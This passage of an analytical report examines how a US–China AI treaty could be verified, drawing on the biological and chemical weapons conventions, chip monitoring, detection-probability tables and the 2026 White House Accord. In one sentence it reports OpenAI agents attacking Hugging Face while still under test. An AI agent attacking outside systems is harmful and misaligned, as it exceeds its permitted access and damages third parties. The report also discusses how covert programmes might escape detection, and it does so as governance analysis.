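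But the British trial involved willing partners, whereas a treaty would need hardware that could resist tampering by a government that physically held the chips. Current chips probably couldn't do that. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind, and a graduate student with a laptop broke the protection on an Intel security module in 2020. China and America would also have to trust chips designed in the other country, which for America would mean Huawei's.

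Manufacturers can't repair most such flaws after a chip leaves the factory. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is about a sixth of what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest in 2026, so replacement would be expensive but affordable if governments thought the danger was great enough.

Where technical monitoring needs human judgement, someone has to see confidential results. Baker and colleagues mention a suggestion by Harack and colleagues (2025) that volunteer auditors could work in physical isolation. AI agents might eventually do the job instead, since their memory can be wiped afterwards.

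The methods differ greatly in how close they are to use:

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence, interviews and whistleblower programmes | Hidden projects and false declarations | In use in other fields; reliability for AI unknown |
| Satellite images and power records | Large undeclared sites | In use; weak against small or concealed sites |
| Chip registry with random inspections | Chips missing from their declared locations | No international version; needs little new technology |
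| Rerunning parts of declared work | False accounts of how a developer made a model | Researchers have designed tests; false records may defeat them |
| Power sensors and traffic monitors | Undeclared work in a known data centre | Mostly designs |
| Chips that certify their own work | The code and data behind a model | Limited versions exist; not secure enough for a treaty |

Baker and colleagues found in early 2025 that most of the technical problems they listed were receiving little or no work. They knew of one set of research grants worth $4.1 million and another expected to be worth $2 million to $10 million. This is very little money for technology that a treaty between the United States and China might depend on.

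Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is more hopeful, putting the technology for monitoring data centres one to two years from readiness. Scott Alexander, the blog's author, had just recommended grants to organisations developing it, so he knows the field but also has a stake in its success. His forecast assumes that the work is funded, and no government had yet agreed to allow the monitoring devices.

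### How much a cheat could hide

The most specific published estimates come from AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In July 2026 they published "AI 2040: Plan A", a scenario in which the United States and China agree to put nearly all their AI chips in data centres that each side can audit. The forecasters assume that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and that the American government carries out its part competently. According to a passage from their analysis quoted in the discussion below the scenario, China could then obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. They give this range an 80 per cent probability.

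Astral Codex Ten reports that investigators could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which is close to the pessimistic end of that range. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, say that about 99 per cent of AI compute is in large data centres that governments could declare, and that the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. These figures all describe the same plan, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of one another. AI Futures Project also says that its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

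Even if the estimates are right, 1 per cent of the world's compute is a lot. The median estimate in the same discussion was 1.5 million H100 equivalents at the start of the agreement, before accounting for the chance of detection. A cluster that size could complete the run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about ten days. This may be tolerable if the agreement is meant to stop one country from overtaking the others, because the monitored projects would have about a hundred times as much compute. But the agreement would fail if its aim is to stop anyone from building a system as capable as that run would produce.

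These figures describe how much a cheat could divert before the evidence became unambiguous, not the probability of catching a covert programme. A government might become suspicious much earlier. Baker and colleagues describe the effectiveness of whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence as "unclear". Nobody has the data to be much more precise, because there has not yet been an AI treaty that a state could break.

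Large AI projects are easier to verify than biological ones because they need chips that inspectors can count and use power that outsiders can detect, whereas biological inspectors had to judge whether a laboratory's story made sense. The claim that AI is as hard to verify as biology is closer to the truth for small projects. Research on algorithms and retraining someone else's model may both need few chips. Neither would show up in satellite images or a registry, so evidence would have to come mainly from people.

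### Fewer people who could talk

The Soviet case may give too much confidence that insiders would expose a secret AI programme. Biopreparat was part of a biological weapons programme with about 65,000 staff, yet no senior insider defected with a full account until 14 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

AI projects are far smaller. Baker and colleagues counted 287 contributors named in the paper on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. These counts leave out many people who build and maintain data centres or work for suppliers. Still, they are closer to the 500 or so who worked on Iraq's biological programme than to the Soviet total.

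Most Soviet staff did not know they were helping to break a treaty, so headcount exaggerates the number of possible witnesses. An AI researcher would probably know what kind of model the team was training, but not what the government had told inspectors. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that employees be allowed to see some of their employer's declarations in confidence and meet inspectors regularly in person. Inspectors could also offer rewards and accept anonymous reports. A government determined to cheat could still choose a small, loyal team and watch it closely, as the KGB did.

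AI could make that team smaller still. Anthropic says its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September, Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The company made that assessment using its own models. OpenAI said the same month that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

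These are the companies' own measurements, and they don't show that a laboratory could dismiss a quarter of its researchers. When Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers, the agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. People also still set the direction of research at both companies.

Suppose 300 people know about a covert programme and there is a 10 per cent chance each year that at least one of them exposes it. If a smaller team reduced that number to 100, the yearly chance would fall to about 3.5 per cent, assuming each person is equally likely to talk and decides independently.

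If AI systems replaced human researchers, fewer people would be able to report a secret programme. Developers might partly make up for this by training those systems to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove that training, but the people who removed it would know what they had done. People would still have to build the data centre and obtain the chips.

### Less time to find them

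The Soviet programme lasted so long that even a small yearly chance of exposure could have made its eventual discovery likely. If the chance of exposure is the same each year, *p*, the probability that a programme stays secret for *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With an illustrative *p* of 10 per cent, that probability is 0.81 for two years but 0.21 for 15 years.

| Yearly chance of exposure | Still secret after 2 years | After 5 years | After 15 years |
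|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.21 |
| 30 per cent | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.005 |
| 70 per cent | 0.09 | 0.002 | almost 0 |

We can't work out the true yearly chance of exposure from one historical case, and that chance would change over the life of a programme. A programme is probably easiest to notice while it is buying chips and recruiting staff. But the table shows why a method that eventually exposed a Soviet programme might be too slow for AI. Other governments would need about a 68 per cent chance of exposing a two-year programme each year to have a 90 per cent chance of exposing it before it finished.

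Several weak methods could together detect a secret programme more reliably than any one of them alone. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification: features built into chips, traffic monitors, power sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If each independently had a 10 per cent chance of exposing a programme in a given year, the combined chance would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 per cent. The programme would then have only a 28 per cent chance of lasting two years undetected. In practice, a small, loyal team would weaken whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all at once, so the benefit of combining methods would be smaller.

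Two years is also an assumption, and the time a covert programme needs depends on how many chips it has. AI Futures Project estimates that a project with a tenth of the compute would take about six times as long to go through an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, with an 80 per cent range of 3.5 to eight times. If the same ratio held for a further tenfold cut, a project with a hundredth of the compute would take about 36 times as long. Astral Codex Ten uses this reasoning when it reports that a programme using hidden chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A programme with a 10 per cent risk of exposure each year has a 35 per cent chance of staying secret for ten years.

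Counting chips is useful even if inspectors never find the hidden ones, because a cheat with fewer chips has to keep the secret for longer. The benefit would largely disappear if the cheat stole the weights of an advanced model from a permitted project. It would also shrink if the permitted projects' research leaked, because a covert team could then use better algorithms on the chips it already had.

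## Chemical weapons, general-purpose technology and other rival comparisons

International inspectors have visited commercial chemical plants since 1997. Chemistry is dual-use and mostly in private hands, so these inspections cast doubt on the idea that nobody can inspect a field like biology or AI. Some other critics of the biological precedent think AI is a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that no weapons treaty can help govern. Others think pathogens and AI systems are too different to compare.

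### How the chemical treaty works

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) opened for signature in 1993, took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. It bans developing, making, holding and using chemical weapons. Like the BWC, it has a general-purpose criterion, but it also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that inspectors use to decide where to look.

Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention covers nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use. A country may hold at most one tonne of them in total, for purposes such as testing gas masks. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used in ballpoint ink and can be converted to mustard gas in one step. Schedule 3 covers bulk industrial chemicals such as phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is now used to make plastics. A government must declare any plant that makes more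 than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical a year, and inspectors may visit sites that make more than 200 tonnes.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, has about 100 inspectors (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, 2026). The inspectors compare each plant with its declaration, check its records and take samples. A member that suspects another of cheating can also demand a challenge inspection at short notice. The suspect can't refuse, and the 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours, according to Wasil and colleagues. The failed biological protocol of 2001 would instead have required a majority vote to approve an investigation.

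### Keeping trade secrets

The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out what inspectors may learn. Agreements for individual plants specify which areas they may enter, which records they may read, and how they take and analyse samples. The host can point out equipment or papers it considers sensitive and irrelevant to the treaty. Plans and photographs can stay locked at the plant between visits.

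Inspectors may ask only for what they need, may not record unrelated things they notice, and may report only facts that bear on compliance. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave. The OPCW gives the host government at least 30 days' notice before clearing an employee to see that government's confidential information. If a secret leaks, the OPCW's director-general must investigate and punish the culprit, but the organisation accepts no liability for the loss.

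These rules work partly because an inspector can test for a banned chemical without learning the temperature or catalyst that makes a company's process profitable. In AI, inspectors want to check the training run, which is itself the valuable process. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) warns that even a series of bare compliance reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable a country's computing is. A rival could also store the data and learn more from it later with better AI. Daley therefore wants the inspected side to be able to check what the monitoring equipment collected, kept and disclosed, but admits that nobody knows whether this would work against a hostile state.

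### Why industry supported inspection

In the 1960s the American chemical industry lobbied against the Geneva Protocol and for more spending on chemical warfare. By 1990 companies were refusing to sell the Army an ingredient for new nerve-gas weapons. *Opting Out of the Iron Triangle* (Winzoski, 2011) attributes the change largely to the industry's wish to repair its reputation, which had suffered from the scandal over Agent Orange, a herbicide that American forces sprayed in Vietnam, and from other disasters. At a conference in Canberra in 1989, the world's chemical industry publicly backed a ban. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence institute, considers this support critical to many countries' decisions to ratify the Chemical Weapons Convention.

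Companies also helped to write the inspection rules. The main American trade association tested them in seven full practice inspections, according to a White House fact sheet from the ratification debate, *Industry, business support CWC* (Federation of American Scientists). The sheet was meant to win votes in the Senate, but its figures suggest why companies could accept the treaty. The White House expected the rules to cover fewer than 2,000 American companies, more than 90 per cent of which would do little more than fill in a two-page form each year. About 140 would receive routine inspections. The treaty also restricts trade with non-members, and the association estimated that staying out would put $500 million to $600 million of yearly trade at risk.

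The treaty's supporters included the trade associations for American drug and biotechnology companies, but four years later the drug industry opposed routine visits under the biological protocol. Its concern for trade secrets therefore did not lead it to oppose all inspections. Chemical inspections mostly covered listed substances that few drug companies made in quantity, whereas biological visits would have taken inspectors close to the companies' production strains.

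### What the inspectors found and missed

By July 2023 CWC members had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared up to then, about 72,000 tonnes, and OPCW inspectors had verified the destruction. The BWC has no comparable achievement. But the CWC's drafters hoped members would use its strongest power, the challenge inspection, and Baker and colleagues note that nobody has ever carried one out. An early assessment, Arms Control Association's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, blamed a lack of political will and criticized routine inspections for becoming less intrusive. A 1998 US law contributed to this by letting the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds.

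Syria has been the treaty's hardest case. It joined in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack on Ghouta, near Damascus, killed an estimated 1,400 people. President Bashar al-Assad's government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed. But his forces used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017. Inspectors found gaps in Syria's declaration and never accepted it as complete. Russia used its Security Council veto to protect Syria, and the OPCW's members only suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, in 2021.

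After rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government began to cooperate. In August 2025, experts from his chemical weapons programme disclosed an undeclared site, which OPCW inspectors visited the next year (OPCW, 2026). In May 2026, inspectors found a large hidden cache that included rockets of the type used at Ghouta, according to *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (Flatoff, 2026). Syria then declared another production plant and two storage sites. In August, the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs, its first such operation in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, however, and 19 of 26 questions about the original declaration remain open, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*.

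When the United States rejected the proposed protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001, it argued that inspections would create false confidence. Inspections in Syria did not have that effect, because the OPCW said for years that it could not vouch for the government's declaration of its chemical weapons. But the OPCW couldn't find the missing weapons until the government that had hidden them was gone, and then it needed help from insiders, as the British and Americans had needed with Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program.

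Russia is a better example of false confidence. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared stockpile. Less than six months later, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and no government asked for a challenge inspection.

Both cases concern secret state programmes, so they are a poor test of routine visits to commercial plants. Those visits have continued for nearly three decades without turning the chemical industry against the treaty. ICCA, the industry's international association, says the industry still considers itself a partner in verification as well as its subject.

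### What chemistry had that AI lacks

The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that inspectors can work in a civilian, dual-use industry. Vaynman and Volpe accepted this when they grouped chemistry with nuclear technology in their theory. Inspectors might not be able to do the same in AI, because chemistry had several advantages.

Sarin has no civilian use, so finding it in a factory is strong evidence of a violation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that AI inspectors would instead have to judge whether an AI system's abilities were dangerous. People qualified to make that judgement would be expensive to hire, since senior engineers in frontier AI may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year, while inspectors at the IAEA and OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000. The OPCW also loses experienced people because it limits employment to seven years.

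Chemical weapons change slowly too, and the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists have changed even more slowly. Members agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. If the compute needed for a given AI ability falls threefold a year, it falls about twelvefold in 27 months, so a compute limit revised at that pace would be badly out of date before the new figure took effect.

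The most important difference from AI is that no chemical company depended on selling nerve gas. The ban required only paperwork and some inspections from the industry, whereas a limit on frontier training would restrict AI companies' main business. Governments also had less at stake because, as with germ weapons, the major powers no longer highly valued what they were giving up. In 1990, before negotiators finished the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stocks.

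Advanced chips could partly replace the listed chemicals as the thing to monitor, because inspectors can count them. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose adapting the OPCW's methods to compute by collecting usage records from chips and cloud companies, auditing large data centres, and holding challenge inspections when someone suspects a breach of the limit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would go further and have unusual patterns of computing trigger an inspection automatically, so that no government has to accuse another. This would address the CWC's worst weakness, but governments that have never used their right to demand an inspection might not agree to inspections that start without a request.

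### AI as electricity

Some writers reject every weapons precedent, including the chemical one, because they see AI as a general-purpose technology rather than a weapon. In *General Purpose Technologies* (1995), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg define such a technology as one that spreads through much of the economy, keeps improving, and leads to further inventions in the industries that adopt it. Steam power, electricity and computing are the usual examples.

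The political scientist Michael Horowitz applied the idea to military power in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018). He describes AI as an enabler, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a weapon. Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe developed the comparison in *Engines of Power* (2023), a study of how electricity changed armed forces. They argue that its effects were broad, slow to arrive and often indirect, and that such technologies favour countries with a strong civilian industry. If AI is similar, a treaty to limit military AI would be about as impractical as one to limit military electricity, because negotiators would have no distinct object to ban and each government would be giving up part of its economy.

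In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish inventing an AI method from putting it to use. They expect the second step to take decades because organisations have to change how they work. Factories took roughly 40 years to get the full benefit of electric motors because owners had to redesign their buildings and routines.

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose restricting who can have powerful models because they think restrictions would be hard to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall, and would concentrate power in a few companies. They would rather strengthen defences at the points an attacker has to get past. A marketer and a fraudster can ask a model for the same persuasive email, for example, so email filters are a better place to stop the fraud.

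This argument is persuasive about most uses of AI. But chemistry is also useful throughout the economy, and the Chemical Weapons Convention leaves nearly all of it alone. An AI treaty could likewise cover only the largest training runs, and not companies that use AI to answer customers' questions.

Governments have also restricted computers themselves. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a joint body called CoCom to limit exports of advanced technology to communist countries. The looser Wassenaar Arrangement succeeded it in 1996. Wasil and colleagues explain that its members agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides how to apply them and there are no inspections. The lists change only by consensus, and Russia has used its membership to obstruct updates since it invaded Ukraine.

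The history of export controls on computers is discouraging. In 1996 American exporters needed a licence to sell a civilian buyer in China or Russia a computer that could perform more than 7 billion theoretical operations a second. By 2002 the government had raised the limit to 190 billion because ordinary computers kept reaching it.

Controls on software were even less effective. American law treated strong encryption as a munition in 1991, when the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad. The government investigated Zimmermann for about three years without bringing charges, and by 2000 it had lifted most controls on commercial encryption.

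Computing therefore offers precedents for controlling AI, and they support much of Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism. Their argument is weaker where a system could do serious harm before anyone adopts it. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably reply that better computer security would have contained the agents, and one incident can't settle the matter. But their expectation of slow adoption does little to reassure people who mainly fear an accident during development.

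### Manheim's objection

David Manheim, who has worked on both biological and AI risks, argues in *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* (2024) that the differences between the two are more compelling than the similarities. He begins with the "attack surface", the range of points at which a threat can do damage. Pathogens attack bodies, which change little, have evolved defences and are studied extensively. AI could do harm through computer systems, infrastructure, markets, courts and politics, few of which were designed to withstand it.

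Readers objected in the comments that pathogens can also attack crops and ecosystems, and that immunologists would hardly call their field well understood. Manheim replied that other hosts are fairly stable targets too. He pointed out that biologists have reliable but expensive ways to test whether a vaccine is safe, while nobody can establish that an AI system is safe without deploying it. This is a good answer about the hazards. A human body may be easier to defend than a power grid, but that doesn't affect whether inspectors can tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory.

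The rest of Manheim's post compares institutions. Biology has disease reporting, laboratory standards and an international weapons ban, the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), whereas AI, as he described it, had no required standards and no body to receive incident reports. California's law has since filled a small part of that gap. Biology lacked many of its present safeguards when scientists met at Asilomar in 1975, so their absence in AI is a reason to study how biologists built them. Manheim also overstates the BWC's success. He says that breaches in the past decades have been limited to a few small, unsuccessful attempts, which is defensible only for the years after the Soviet programme ended.

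One commenter questioned whether it makes sense to weigh all the similarities against all the differences, since whether two things are alike depends on why someone is asking. Two people may have nearly identical hearts but very different tastes in films. Manheim partly agreed and suggested that "often an unhelpful analogy" might have been a better title. He accepts narrow comparisons, such as the claim that countries may pursue both AI and biological weapons because they seem powerful, without appreciating what happens if they escape control. But he strongly opposes the general claim that AI needs the same regulation as pathogens.

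His objection is therefore a sound reason not to apply biology's rules wholesale to AI, but the two fields can still be compared one governance problem at a time. The hazards still matter to some of those problems. Health officials can respond to an outbreak with quarantine, hospitals and sometimes vaccines. Regulators who planned to deal with a dangerous AI system after its release would have far fewer tools.

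### A precedent for each question

The nuclear precedent is strongest for frontier training. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three types of nuclear agreement and concluded that verifying AI training on thousands of specialised chips would be about as hard as problems nuclear negotiators had already managed. That conclusion depends on governments preparing secure, affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system that they could quickly complete once they had the political will. Daley is more cautious and places frontier compute somewhere between missile silos and biotechnology.

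Counting chips does much less to stop finished models from spreading. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) predicts that hardware controls will not be enough to prevent misuse. Encryption software is a closer precedent for the spread of models than a pathogen is, because people need little tacit knowledge to use a copied program.

The best way to check compliance with a treaty depends on how many countries join. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification arrangements in 33 treaties and found that multilateral treaties used an institution's inspectors 47.4 per cent of the time, against 4.9 per cent for bilateral treaties. The table assumes a wider agreement, but one between only the United States and China might instead follow the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which 30 American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and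 Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah.

| Governance question | Best precedent | Why it fits | Where it fits badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limiting frontier training | Nuclear safeguards and arms control | The work needs a scarce physical input and happens at few sites | The compute needed for a given ability keeps falling |
| Stopping the spread of finished models | Export controls on encryption | Anyone can copy a released file, and nobody can recall it | Models need chips to run, and developers can keep the weights private |
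| Overseeing research | Biosafety rules and advance review of dangerous experiments | Well-meaning civilians can create the danger, and reviewers can match precautions to each experiment | Biology's rules rely on public funding, so AI would need something closer to nuclear licensing |
| Checking a treaty | Chemical Weapons Convention | Inspectors visit private companies under agreed rules on trade secrets | AI has no equivalent of sarin, and members have never used challenge inspections |

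## What the biological precedent implies for an agreement on AI

The Chemical Weapons Convention may be the better model for checking compliance with a treaty, but an AI agreement could still end up resembling the BWC, because governments might agree on what to forbid long before they agree on inspections. People who have considered this possibility draw conflicting lessons from the BWC's record.

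### Lessons from the BWC

Wasil and colleagues compared the BWC with the IAEA, the START treaties, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Wassenaar Arrangement. They conclude that any AI agreement will probably need effective verification, because the nuclear and chemical regimes relied on inspections and the lack of inspections undermined the BWC. Five cases can't isolate the effect of inspections, since the regimes also differ in how much their members valued what they gave up.

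In one of the five cases, an agreement failed despite good verification. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and extensive monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The IAEA reported that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and Iran then began to break the limits. Even when inspectors can show a government that its rival is complying, they can't make that government keep its own commitments.

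Some people value the Biological Weapons Convention as a public standard, even though it has no inspectors. No government now claims a right to biological weapons. The Soviet Union and Iraq hid theirs and lied about them, whereas most nuclear-armed states openly defend their arsenals.

Campaigners hope to create a similar standard for AI by persuading governments to agree on "red lines", meaning uses or abilities of AI that every country would forbid. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asked governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026. The campaign's examples included giving AI control of nuclear weapons and letting AI systems copy themselves without human approval. Its organisers cited the BWC and the NPT as evidence that hostile powers can agree on binding rules. But the call demanded robust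 enforcement, which the BWC has never had, so the campaigners were not proposing to copy that treaty's design.

The standard did make biological weapons less useful. A secret weapon can't frighten an enemy into holding back, so the Soviet Union gave up most of the deterrent value of its germ weapons by hiding them. Secrecy would be less of a handicap in AI, because a hidden system could still do research or break into foreign networks. A company that hid a system would lose the income from selling it, but a government might not care about that income.

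Early decisions about a treaty can also be hard to change. The BWC's drafters left out inspectors, and half a century later its members are still discussing whether to add any. An AI agreement that began without inspectors might never get them, too.

But governments sometimes change their minds about what serves their interests. American opponents of the 1972 treaty on missile defences fought it for about 30 years before President Bush announced in December 2001 that the United States would leave. His administration had rejected the biological protocol that July. A change of mind can also strengthen a treaty. After the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear work in 1991, IAEA members agreed on an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places in countries that accept it. Reformers could build on the inspectors, budget and board that the IAEA already had.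 An AI agreement could start with modest checks and improve later if it had a permanent staff and a majority of members could strengthen its rules.

The lesson least favourable to an agreement is that only honest governments obey a treaty nobody can enforce. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, hoped that Trump and Xi would agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. *Silly* (2026), a post on a personal blog, calls relying on an enemy to keep such a promise "national suicide", and asks how America would detect a violation before the weapon was used.

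The BWC's history gives some support to this fear, since the United States was destroying its stockpile while the Soviet Union expanded its programme. But America lost little by complying, because it had nuclear weapons. It would also lose very little by complying with the ban Amodei wanted, since it has already renounced biological weapons. It would lose much more by keeping to a limit on frontier training while a rival cheated.

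### When cheating pays

A simple model helps to weigh these lessons. Suppose a government gains *g* if it cheats and nobody finds out, and loses *L* if others catch it. Keeping the agreement is worth zero. If others catch a cheat with probability *p*, the expected value of cheating is:

(1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*

Cheating has no expected benefit if this is zero or less, so *p* must be at least *g*/(*g* + *L*). The units are arbitrary because only the ratio of the gain to the loss matters.

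| Case | Gain (*g*) | Loss (*L*) | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon of little value, serious penalty | 1 | 4 | 0.20 |
| Highly valued technology, serious penalty | 20 | 4 | 0.83 |
| Weapon of little value, weak penalty | 1 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Highly valued technology, weak penalty | 20 | 0.25 | 0.99 |

American officials in 1972 thought that a rival had little to gain from germ weapons. If they were right, and the penalty was serious, a one-in-five chance of detection would have been enough to deter cheating. Satellites, spies and defectors might have provided that chance without inspectors, so it was reasonable to tolerate a weak treaty.

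The same treaty would fail for a technology worth 20 times as much. Other governments would need an 83 per cent chance of catching the cheat, or about 59 per cent each year for a two-year programme. The six independent methods imagined earlier would give them only a 72 per cent chance of exposing such a programme, which would be more than enough to protect a ban on a weapon of little value but falls short of the 83 per cent needed here.

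The gain from cheating can also grow after governments sign an agreement, because new science can make a weapon more attractive, as biotechnology did for Soviet commanders. If members can strengthen the agreement's checks only by consensus, a chance of detection that was adequate at first may soon be too low. This is a particular danger with AI, because its abilities improve within months.

In the table, weak penalties raise the necessary chance of detection almost as much as a valuable technology does. Even when there is little to gain, reducing the loss from 4 to 0.25 raises that chance from 20 to 80 per cent. This resembles the Soviet case, in which Western governments knew about the programme after Pasechnik defected but responded mainly with private protests and requests for visits. If Soviet leaders had expected nothing worse, even good inspectors might not have deterred them.

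The relevant probability is therefore the chance that other governments both detect a violation and punish it. If inspectors found 90 per cent of violations but governments punished only half of those, 45 per cent of violations would be punished. The Security Council would be little help against the United States or China, because both hold vetoes. Other countries could still impose their own sanctions, but they might be reluctant to lose trade with a country that large.

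The model also assumes that a government caught cheating loses what it gained. UN inspectors, for example, supervised the demolition of Iraq's main biological weapons plant. But a government that has finished training a forbidden AI system could surrender the data centre and keep a copy of the weights. If it keeps the whole gain, cheating has no expected benefit only when *pL* is at least *g*. A 25 per cent chance of detection is still enough if the gain is 1 and the loss is 4, but if the gain is 20, even certain detection would not deter the government. Inspectors therefore need to find a violation before the system is finished, or governments need penalties larger than the benefit of having it.

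An agreement can also reduce the gain from cheating, because a government with only a few hidden chips would probably end up with a weaker system. If the shortage of chips stretched its programme to ten years, with a 10 per cent chance of exposure each year, others would have a 65 per cent chance of catching it. If being caught meant a loss of 4, that chance would be enough to deter cheating for a gain of up to about 7.

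### What the model leaves out

A government that keeps the agreement can still be punished by mistake. If the chance of this is 10 per cent, keeping the agreement becomes less attractive, and the chance of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 20 to 28 per cent for a weapon of little value. Heavier penalties make such mistakes more harmful to honest governments. If there were no false accusations, a technology worth 20 would need a penalty of 80 to keep the necessary chance of detection at 20 per cent. But with a 10 per cent chance of error, raising the penalty from 4 to 80 would increase an honest government's expected loss from 0.4 to 8. Many governments would refuse to join on those terms, particularly after the false American claims about Iraq's biological weapons in 2002.

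Fear of a rival's cheating has a similar effect. Suppose a government sees a one-in-five chance that its rival has a secret programme, and would lose 20 if the rival had one and it did not. Having its own would avoid an expected loss of 4. Its gain from cheating therefore rises from 1 to 5, and the chance of detection needed to deter it rises from 20 to 56 per cent. Inspections can reduce this fear by finding nothing, so they are useful even when nobody cheats. The same fear makes governments reluctant to act alone. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses game theory to explain why a slowdown by one country wouldn't work.

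The model also treats a government as one person weighing drawbacks and benefits. In the Soviet Union, military money helped Ovchinnikov rebuild his field, while the whole country bore the risk of exposure. People who gain from a secret programme have good reason to exaggerate its benefits and play down that risk.

A shared standard can discourage cheating even when the cheat isn't caught, because scientists may refuse to help or leaders may feel ashamed of what they are doing. If this lowers the value of cheating by 0.5, the chance of detection needed to deter it falls from 20 to 10 per cent for a weapon of little value, but only from 83 to 81 per cent for a technology worth 20. The campaign for red lines may therefore do most to prevent uses of AI that governments don't much want, such as letting a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons. It would do much less to restrain training that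 governments think could decide who leads the world.

None of these numbers is a measurement, and nobody knows what a government would gain from a secret AI programme. But the model suggests that the lack of inspectors was not the BWC's only important weakness, and that adding inspectors to an AI agreement would not be enough if violators expected no serious penalty.

### The White House Accord

As of December 2026, the nearest thing to an American agreement on frontier AI is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general. Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), describes a single page of voluntary commitments. Trump called the arrangement "self-policing".

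Each company promises to monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to try to stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. Both report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must get any problems fixed.

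According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord creates no new legal requirements, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method. One company's auditor might therefore approve controls that another's would reject.

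Like the BWC, the accord relies on its members to police themselves and has no common inspectorate. It is weaker than the BWC because it is not binding law and sets no limit on how capable a model may be or how fast a company may develop it, whereas the BWC forbids a category of weapons. But each company has agreed to let an outsider check its controls, which BWC members have never had to do.

The value of that check depends on who sees the results. Under the accord, the auditor reports to the company's own board. Rival companies, which might slow down if they knew everyone else was doing so, have no right to read the report. Most of the BWC's declarations are also closed to the public, but other members can read them.

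A company that broke its promises would risk bad publicity and perhaps the loss of some customers. The accord adds no fine or loss of licence, so it resembles the weak-penalty case in the model. If a company expected a large commercial advantage from cutting corners, the accord alone would deter it only if it thought it would almost certainly be caught.

The accord also doesn't cover Chinese developers or secret government projects, so it can't reassure a foreign government. It could still help prepare for stricter rules. The companies have agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards, which a future inspector would need to judge whether a company was complying. A new government body, the Super Intelligence Force, is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities early in 2027, but it isn't required to propose binding rules.

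### The US–China dialogue

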